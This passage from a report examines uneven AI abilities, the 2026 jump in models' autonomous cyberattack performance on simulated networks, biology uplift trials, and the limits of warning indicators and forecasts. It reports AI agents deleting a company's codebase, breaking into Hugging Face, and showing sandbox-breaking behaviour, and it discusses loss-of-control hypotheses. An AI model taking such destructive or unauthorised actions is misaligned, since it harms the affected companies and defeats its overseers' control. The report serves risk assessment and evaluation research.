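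Multiplying the probabilities assumes that success at one part of a task doesn't change the chance of success at another, which is often untrue of real tasks. If a model gets everything wrong when it loses track of the goal, its failures will tend to fall in the same attempts, and more attempts will succeed completely than the formula predicts. If an early step alerts defenders, the later steps become harder and the formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success.

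The main result holds even if the failures aren't independent. The whole task can't succeed more often than its weakest part, so its chance of success before the improvement is at most 0.20. After the improvement, the parts' chances of failure add up to 0.30 (four of 0.05 and one of 0.10), so the chance that every part works is at least 0.70.

Repeated attempts are a bigger complication. With ten independent tries at the weak part, the model would succeed at least once with probability $1 - 0.80^{10}$, or 0.89. That is almost as good as having the skilled helper. Retrying works only if the model can tell a success from a failure, failures don't damage the plan, and the errors are random. On Li and colleagues' everyday questions, most errors were systematic, so asking again would not have fixed them.

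### When unevenness protects

The invented model above has an average ability of 0.80. A perfectly even model with the same average would have 0.80 in all five.

| What the act requires | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, at which the uneven model is strong | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| All five abilities, with no human help | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| All five, with a person who raises the uneven model's weakest ability to 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

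In the last row, the same person helps the even model with the same part, but the even model has less room to improve there. For a fixed average, a product is largest when all its factors are equal, so evenness helps a model that has to do everything itself. The uneven model is more dangerous in the first and last rows, though the first row would reverse if the act needed the uneven model's weak ability.

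The reassuring argument is therefore strongest for a catastrophe that an AI system causes alone. When the system needs people's help, that need also gives some protection that the table leaves out. An accomplice may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police, and a plan that needs people to carry it out can't run in thousands of copies at once.

### If the gaps close together

Some people who take AI risk very seriously expect unevenness to disappear. They think improvements in general ability will remove the weaknesses, and all the dangers that require abilities AI now lacks will arrive at about the same time.

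Toner gives several examples of this expectation. One is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can do everything a human remote worker can, so an employer can use it without reorganizing anything. Another is the belief that once AI can do AI research, it will correct whatever it is still bad at. She thinks the clearest example is a chart by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. It labels GPT-2 a preschooler, GPT-3 an elementary schooler and GPT-4 a smart high schooler, and continues the line to an automated AI researcher. Placing models on a scale of human ages makes sense only if their abilities grow together, as a child's do. GPT-5.4's lopsided scores against the norms for thirteen-year-olds do not fit that pattern.

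Dangers could still arrive together even if AI abilities are uneven. If several kinds of harm have the same bottleneck, perhaps the ability to stick to a long plan, one improvement would make all of them possible.

Steady progress in many abilities can also look like a sudden improvement on tasks that need all of them. If all five abilities rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the chance of completing a task that needs all five goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. This is a problem for LeCun's argument that AI improves gradually across many fields and therefore can't suddenly produce a system that dominates humanity.

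The prediction about automated research is harder to assess. Research needs several abilities too, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering well but judged badly which ideas to pursue. Morris and colleagues point out that good engineering may be enough to speed up machine-learning research, because engineering slows much of it. A model with abilities this uneven, excellent at programming but poor at forming ideas, could still accelerate the work of people who have ideas.

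Faster research would close some gaps sooner than others. A business strategy may take years to show whether it works, and more computing power would not shorten that time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats continued unevenness as a real possibility, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether unevenness is a fundamental property of AI or a result of comparing it with people. Morris and colleagues say a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked, but they expect AI abilities to stay uneven.

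### The order of arrival

Toner says that continued jaggedness is consistent with AI eventually surpassing people at most or all things, and with severe disruption before then. She thinks people who expect a smooth outcome focus too much on where AI will end up, and should pay more attention to the order in which abilities arrive, the time between them, and how intensively people can use each one. Some abilities might be easy to run at 100,000 times the present scale while others are still hard to use once.

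She compares the process to a box of fluid heated from below and cooled from above. In the simulation she showed, it was easy to predict that the temperatures would eventually even out. Until then, the fluid formed swirls and patches of intense heat and cold, and the final average was a poor guide to the temperature of any particular bit of fluid.

The order in which models gain abilities matters. Suppose that models learn to find flaws in software in 2027 and to repair them reliably in 2029. For two years, attackers can find flaws faster than anyone can fix them. If the dates are reversed, defenders may have repaired most of the important flaws before attackers have a tool for finding them. Models have the same abilities by 2030 in both cases, but in the first there have been two years of attacks. Morris and colleagues similarly worry that an unexpected spike in models' ability to find vulnerabilities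 could compromise power grids or banks before defences mature.

The order in which AI abilities arrive also affects politics. Toner argues that it determines who gains power, who feels threatened and who can manage the next step, and that these outcomes influence which abilities developers build next.

### Spiky systems and smooth systems

Morris and colleagues offer two opposing hypotheses about whether a jagged or a smooth profile of abilities is more dangerous. According to the first, a system with superhuman ability in coding or science but little awareness of context may lack the common sense to operate safely, which they call the "Golem Problem". It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, and it could also be easier to misuse. According to the second, a very jagged system is a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields without people,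 so it poses less risk of escaping human control than a smooth one would.

Incidents with AI agents give the first hypothesis some support. In July 2025 an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Toner describes a milder case, in which Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. Claude showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up their cost. Its mistakes were harmless mainly because it had little authority.

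LeCun's defence of current systems also fits the Golem Problem well. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed leaky test environments and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He meant this as reassurance, but a capable system that breaks into another company while doing what it was asked to do is close to what Morris and colleagues describe.

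The argument for the second hypothesis is that narrow systems lack the abilities they would need to escape control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver. The car would be highly autonomous and intelligent, but its risk of escaping control would be negligible because it could only drive. The product rule supports the same conclusion for plans with many parts, since the even model above was twice as likely as the uneven one to complete all five parts on its own.

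Both hypotheses can be true, because one is mostly about accidents and misuse and the other about loss of control. A model that became less jagged might cause fewer accidents but be more capable of acting against its operators, so a single index of jaggedness could not show whether the change was an improvement.

The second hypothesis also assumes that people who fill a model's gaps will notice when something is wrong. Morris and colleagues warn in the same paper that a model's impressive abilities in some areas can lead users to overestimate the rest and trust it too much. A person who supplies the missing step without understanding the others provides very little oversight.

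Morris and colleagues have no data on either hypothesis and call for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks. Researchers could start by giving models with similar average ability but different profiles the same long tasks in a simulated company, then counting damaging mistakes separately from plans completed without help. Matching the averages is essential because newer models may be both more capable and less jagged, so simply comparing old and new models would not separate the two effects.

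### Advancing defence early

In the written version of her talk, Toner added that jaggedness is a particular concern for anyone who hopes to use good AI against bad AI, for example by automating AI safety research or strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. If progress stays uneven, these defensive abilities could be among those that lag. She therefore argues for advancing them now rather than waiting for better models, which might be reasonable if all abilities improved together.

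This advice works only if effort can influence where the spikes in ability appear. Karpathy's account of training suggests that it can, at least where a program can check the results. Tests can check a software repair within minutes, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a plan for containing an epidemic would work. By that reasoning, cyberdefence should respond to early investment more readily than biodefence, and biodefence may need the head start more.

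Some defensive abilities are also hard to separate from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix could find the same flaws for an attacker. Advancing that ability early helps defenders only if they get it first and can repair systems faster than others can exploit them. The speed of repair depends partly on how quickly hospitals, banks and power companies install the fixes.

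## The order in which dangerous abilities have appeared

Between April and December 2026, AI models went from sometimes taking over a weakly defended simulated network to reliably taking over a hardened one. No comparable advance has appeared in biology, where the largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no clear benefit, or in automated AI research, where the available figures conflict. The ability to carry out cyberattacks therefore seems to have come first. Differences in testing may partly explain this order, because researchers tested the three fields in different ways and on models of different ages.

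### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs mock attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

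In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model, which was also the first to finish a second range, Cooling Tower. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, with stronger security and no planted way in.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts completed successfully |
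|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

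The rise from 3 to 6 out of 10 could easily be chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. Even a real improvement of that size would require only a small gain in reliability. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each step would finish 30% of its attempts, and one with a 98.4% chance would finish 60%.

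The Zero Energy results are much harder to attribute to chance. Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78%. Vishal Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may be for the fastest run. AISI had spent five months building the range.

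None of these results shows that a model can defeat an organisation that is actively defending itself. The two earlier ranges had no defenders, and the models started with access to the network. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in defences for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though not login details. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

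OpenAI's assessments moved in the same direction. Its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "High" or "Critical" level of ability. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In August it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached that level.

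A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal. OpenAI based its judgment partly on tests by experts, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. The seven months between the two announcements are a rough measure of progress, because OpenAI set the levels and judged its own models against them.

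### Biology

The main evidence from a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience were randomly given either internet access alone or internet access plus the leading language models without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

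Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which would mean the models slightly reduced success, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, one more in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

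The trial is therefore consistent with models making success anywhere from much less likely to more than twice as likely. At the top of the interval, the completion rate would rise only from 6.6% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates, of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

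The researchers combined results from all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give. Participants with models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

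By contrast, Hong and colleagues cite research in which leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning laboratory work and troubleshooting. A written test is a component test, since it measures knowledge but not whether anyone can use it. Novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

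Lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined one task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). Participants had to choose materials from a list before doing the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many had also requested wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate in the hands-on part may have been 41% rather than 21%.

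If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, choosing the materials required no physical skill, and models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

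The models in the trial were from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the trial's last weeks. No one appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, so the best laboratory evidence available in December was more than a year out of date.

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not its threshold for novel ones. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons either. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes some of the evidence, from an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a problem involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model,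 up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic reported that the model still overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because models can save experts time on reading and analysis while giving novices little help in a laboratory. Saying that a model has crossed a threshold for known weapons is also a judgment about risk, which can be made without anyone having shown that a novice could make such a weapon.

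### AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads". The figure was 26% for August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised the part that Claude led. An outside researcher would need to rate a sample of the same work to find out how much of the rise came from how the models rated it.

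Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74%, and research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require cutting the total time in half. The real effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up work that people lead, or smaller if Claude leads some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

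By November, METR estimated that AI was accelerating research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research. Zvi disputes this judgment and argues that METR's estimate leaves no room for confidence in it. METR's figure applies to a different internal model, though Zvi considers the two reasonably close in ability. It also covers acceleration across the whole company, which is hard to attribute to a single model.

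The disagreement is partly about how to define the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons since the previous report. The date on which a model crosses one of these thresholds therefore depends on the new definition as well as on the model.

### Why cyber came first

Hacking has three obvious advantages for a language model. People have written a great deal about it, a program can check whether an attack worked, and it requires no physical work. Comparing the three fields gives some idea of how much each advantage matters.

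| Field | Plentiful text | Automatic checking | No physical step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biology | Yes | Rarely | No |
| AI research | Yes | For engineering, much less for choosing ideas | Yes |

The abundance of text is the part of the explanation that best fits the retrieval account. Public records of software flaws contain many worked examples, and a model could learn answers or templates from them. When Anthropic tested models on 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of that success could be recall, since the flaws were already public.

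OpenAI had the same concern about its tests. After Astra scored 100% on a set of known flaws, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that had not been public. It can't have memorized those two, though it may have recognized a kind of mistake it had seen in other code.

Zero Energy is also hard to explain as recall. AISI had built the network privately and turned off internet access during the tests. It saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, and described this as original security research of a kind it had not seen in earlier tests. The network's systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models might have known about some of the flaws from training, but they still had to combine what they learned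 into a complete attack.

Text alone can't explain the order, because biology also has an enormous literature. Models have learned enough from it to beat experts on written tests, but this knowledge did not clearly help novices in the laboratory. GPT-5.6 Sol probably learned from most of the same public writing on security as Astra, yet it never solved Zero Energy.

Karpathy's explanation based on verifiable rewards fits hacking, because a program can automatically score a model's attempts at thousands of exercises, whereas a cell culture takes days to succeed or fail. During an attack, a model can also try something, see whether it worked and try again, which would help even if developers had never trained it on hacking.

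The absence of a physical step is a feature of the work, and it fits retrieval and general reasoning equally well. Physical steps matter in biology, but the reanalysis of the trial found that models also gave bad advice about a choice people could have made entirely on a computer. AI research has no physical step beyond running the computers, but models have not mastered it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were poor at choosing among ideas, a judgment no program can easily check.

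Of the three advantages, therefore, only automatic checking distinguishes cyber from both other fields. With just three fields to compare, this is suggestive at best. Developers have also put a lot of effort into programming, partly because customers pay for it, and much of that ability carries over to finding flaws in code. A better test would compare tasks within cybersecurity. If training emphasis explains the lead, models should be weaker at security work with no automatic check, such as deciding which of a company's weaknesses matters most, even where plenty has been written about it.

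### Whether smaller models find the same flaws

If smaller models can do what the largest ones do, restricting access to the largest gives defenders less time. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers in August 2026 were increasingly worried about cheaper models, which had become much better at hacking.

Anthropic's figures suggest that different models find many of the same flaws. Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of the published flaws and Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, so Opus must have found at least about 79% of the flaws that Mythos found. However, Opus 5.5 is not a small model, and both models may have learned about some of the flaws in training.

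Newly discovered flaws provide a stricter comparison. Anthropic says that a security firm, which it does not name, tested Mythos 5.2 against other leading models. Of the confirmed flaws that Mythos found, five in six had also been found by at least one of the other models, and the rest had been missed by all of them. This is Anthropic's account of a customer's results, and it compares only leading models.

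Whole attacks seem harder to reproduce than individual discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, although GPT-6 Astra solved it every time it had a chance to finish. We would expect this if the probabilities of completing each step multiply, because a moderately less reliable model can then find many individual flaws and still fail at a long attack.

To test smaller models fairly, researchers should give them entire programs, because providing only the faulty section would reveal where to look. The flaws should date from after the models' training ended. Researchers should also count false alarms, because a model that reports a flaw in every section would find all the real ones but be of little use.

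### A real lag or a difference in measurement

A test on a cyber range takes hours or days, and AISI could run it on a new model almost immediately. Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory, 153 participants and eight weeks, and published their results six months after the trial ended. Even if models became useful in both fields on the same day, the evidence would probably appear first in cyber.

Cyber's lead over biology in 2025 looks smaller among models of the same age. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. This estimate is somewhat low because AISI limited how much text the model could process. Even so, no model finished The Last Ones until April 2026. The models in the biology trial were slightly older than Sonnet 4.5, so their poor results do not show that biology was already far behind.

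The evidence for a real lag is better in late 2026. In November, Anthropic assessed the same model, Mythos 5.2, in both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic described it as its most capable model for cybersecurity, and Mozilla reported that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many flaws in scans of Firefox as Mythos 5.1 had. In biology, it improved modestly on an exercise where every plan so far had scored poorly for feasibility. The two tests still have no common scale, and a flaw in Firefox is much easier to confirm than the feasibility of a biological plan.

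The tests also measure different things. AISI measured what models could do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker. Hong and colleagues measured how much models helped people, because language models can't do laboratory work by themselves. Anthropic's index measures a share of the work at one company. Harm would come about differently in each case, so comparing a 100% success rate in one field with a risk ratio of 0.79 in another does not show how far apart the fields are.

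A ranking based only on general-purpose chat models would also miss what specialised models can do in biology. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that specialised models had helped design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

Better component tests can reduce the difference in measurement without removing it. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because the charts and images that scientists choose for publication may be less ambiguous than the ones they work with every day. An agent can attempt these tasks without a laboratory, so researchers can repeat the test on every new model. A good score would still not show whether a person could carry out the work.

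Researchers could measure the lag directly by running the same kind of trial in cyber and biology. They would give novices safe practice tasks in each field, randomly assign them to work with or without a model, and run each trial with both a mid-2025 model and a late-2026 one. If the older model helped equally little in both fields but the newer one raised success much more in cyber than in biology, the lag would be real. If the newer model raised success by similar amounts in both, most of the apparent order would have come from how quickly researchers could test each field.

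## How well warning signs track dangerous abilities

Hacking ability jumped during 2026, so we can check which observations would have given notice of it. A warning sign is evidence that a dangerous ability is coming, found early enough to act on. A good one appears when the ability is on its way and does not appear otherwise.

In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that models will gain some dangerous ability within a year. A test gives an alarm in 80% of cases where the ability is coming and in 20% of cases where it isn't. An alarm then raises the probability from 10% to 31%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to just under 3%. If the test gave an alarm in 80% of cases whether or not the ability was coming, the probability would stay at 10%. Even an accurate alarm can come too late. For example, a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software gains little from a month's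 notice.

### The general index in 2026

Under their safety rules, developers mostly look for spikes in specific dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues propose also tracking the general floor as a leading indicator. They argue that a higher floor makes dangerous spikes more likely because specialised abilities have more to build on. But they warn that a spike could surprise anyone who tracks only the floor.

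The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough test of both claims. It summarizes a model's general level instead of its lowest level across tasks, so it is not strictly a floor. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 the following June, a rise of 7.4 points compared with 6.9 on the trend. That 0.5-point difference is well within the uncertainty in Fable 5's score, which is about 3 points either way, so progress in the first half of 2026 looks ordinary.

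The cyber results from the same months rose well above trend. GPT-5.5 allows the most direct comparison because both Epoch and AISI measured it. On Epoch's index, it scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier. The trend predicted a gain of 1.9. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend. Claude Mythos Preview did too, but it isn't among the April releases in Epoch's table, and the index can't provide early warning about a model that hasn't been scored on it.

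Averaging can hide a spike in one ability. If an index gave equal weight to 40 benchmarks, and a model improved by the equivalent of 20 points on one and not at all on the rest, the index would rise by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in a typical score.

One theory holds that language models learn individual skills abruptly but at different times, so their overall performance seems to improve gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports this theory. The researchers altered a few attention heads, the parts of a network that control which earlier words it draws on, and made an ability appear before the model would have gained it through training. If this also worked for dangerous abilities, evaluators could use it to look for those that are nearly in place, which ordinary tests would miss.

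The index rose before the jump in hacking, as Morris and colleagues would expect, but it had been rising at about the same rate for a year and a half, so it gave no indication of when a spike would come or in which field. A rising index is a reason to keep testing, but it is little help in choosing what to test. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch measures progress in points and AISI measures it in doublings of task length.

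### A trend that changed twice

A trend within a single field avoids the averaging problem. AISI measures cyber tasks by how long they take an expert, and tracks the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to every 4.7 months. By May, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had exceeded both trends.

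Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, the slower trend would reach about 29 minutes by late April 2026 and the faster one about 44 minutes. In fact, GPT-5.5 completed five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, and Mythos Preview completed all six. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. Extrapolating from a single model is crude, but the gap is much too large to be explained by the crude method.

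AISI had called its curve an imperfect model and not a prediction. It had also checked whether the February estimate depended on any one model, and leaving one out gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check shows that the curve fitted past models well, but it can't detect a change of pace that hasn't happened yet. A separate series from METR didn't indicate a coming change either, because its doubling time for software tasks was almost the same, at 4.2 months.

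A trend is useful mainly because it gives an estimate of the time left. If models can now do tasks of length $t$, dangerous tasks have length $T$, and the length doubles every $d$ months, the time left is

$$d \times \log_2 (T/t)$$

If models in November 2025 could do tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous ones, two doublings remained, which would take 16 months at the rate AISI then estimated. In February, a government relying on that estimate would have expected 13 more months. At the revised rate it would have had 6.4, and the next two models arrived ahead of that schedule too.

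The May results also show the test's limits. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours, so it couldn't tell how quickly the newest models' reliability would fall on longer work. It had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Without this limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a task length. On its simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

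Evaluators therefore have to test models under the same limited conditions every time to measure progress, but to show that a model can't do something dangerous, they have to test it under the best conditions an attacker could arrange.

### What forecasters expected

Experts can consider evidence that a fitted curve leaves out, but their record on AI is uneven. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. An AI system reached gold-medal standard on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%.

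The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. That rule would also have missed the jump in hacking.

Later forecasts were closer on some tests. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Among the benchmarks, they most underestimated AI performance on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch's reviewer guessed that some people had not extended the existing trend and others had expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores.

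The table adds two forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The last row comes from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, for which Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people about the trial by Hong and colleagues before its results were known.

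| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Novices with AI models who complete three laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

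The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment on the institute's article that 33% was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had collectively already solved three of the 15.

In biology, experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written test, but overestimated how many novices would succeed in the laboratory with its help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. In the laboratory trial, where o3 was one of the models available, virologists expected 40% of novices with AI to succeed, and superforecasters expected 16%. If experts had corrected the first error by raising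 all their forecasts of AI ability, they would have made the second worse.

Epoch's reviewer counts another biological forecast as too low. The 2025 forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. The reviewer concludes that people underestimated how much models help non-experts. OpenAI's decision is weaker evidence than a test score because it reflects the company's own judgment, and the laboratory trial did not confirm that judgment.

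### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Some researchers have argued that certain abilities can't be forecast. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Accuracy rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted continued failure.

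Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sudden rise came from the scoring. An addition problem usually counts as correct only if every digit is right. When the researchers gave credit for each correct digit, scores rose steadily with model size, Quanta Magazine reported.

A long task with a pass-or-fail score shows the same effect, because the chances of success at each step multiply. If a task has 50 independent steps, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 0.5% to about 60%.

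| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.001% | 4.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 9.0 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 17.5 |
| 0.98 | 36.4% | 31.2 |
| 0.99 | 60.5% | 39.1 |

An evaluator who ran ten attempts with each of the first two models would probably see no complete success from either, though the last column shows that the second model gets more than twice as far. AISI gives this kind of partial credit on its simulated networks by reporting the average number of steps completed as well as the number of full takeovers.

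Evaluators can also use partial credit to estimate how long it will be before a model can complete a task. If a model fails 10% of the steps in a 50-step task and that rate halves every six months, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and then 53% over a year and a half. An evaluator who noticed the falling failure rate early could predict this rise more than a year ahead. The estimate assumes that the rate keeps halving, and a similar assumption failed for AISI's trend.

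Danger can arrive suddenly even when the underlying ability improves smoothly. If an attack succeeds only when every step works, an attacker who completes nine of ten steps gets nothing. A pass-or-fail score tracks the harm from such an attack, even if it is a poor way to study learning. The smoother measures that Schaeffer and colleagues describe give better warning of a sudden change, but they do not make the change any less sudden for the victim.

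Partial credit doesn't always give that warning. Suppose a model completes each step of a 50-step task with probability 0.99, except step 41, which it can't do. It completes 32.8 steps on average before failing, slightly more than a model that is 98% reliable on every step. But the first model never finishes the task, while the second finishes 36% of the time. If a skilled accomplice does step 41, the first model's success rate rises from zero to about 61%. To foresee this, an evaluator has to record which steps fail as well as how many.

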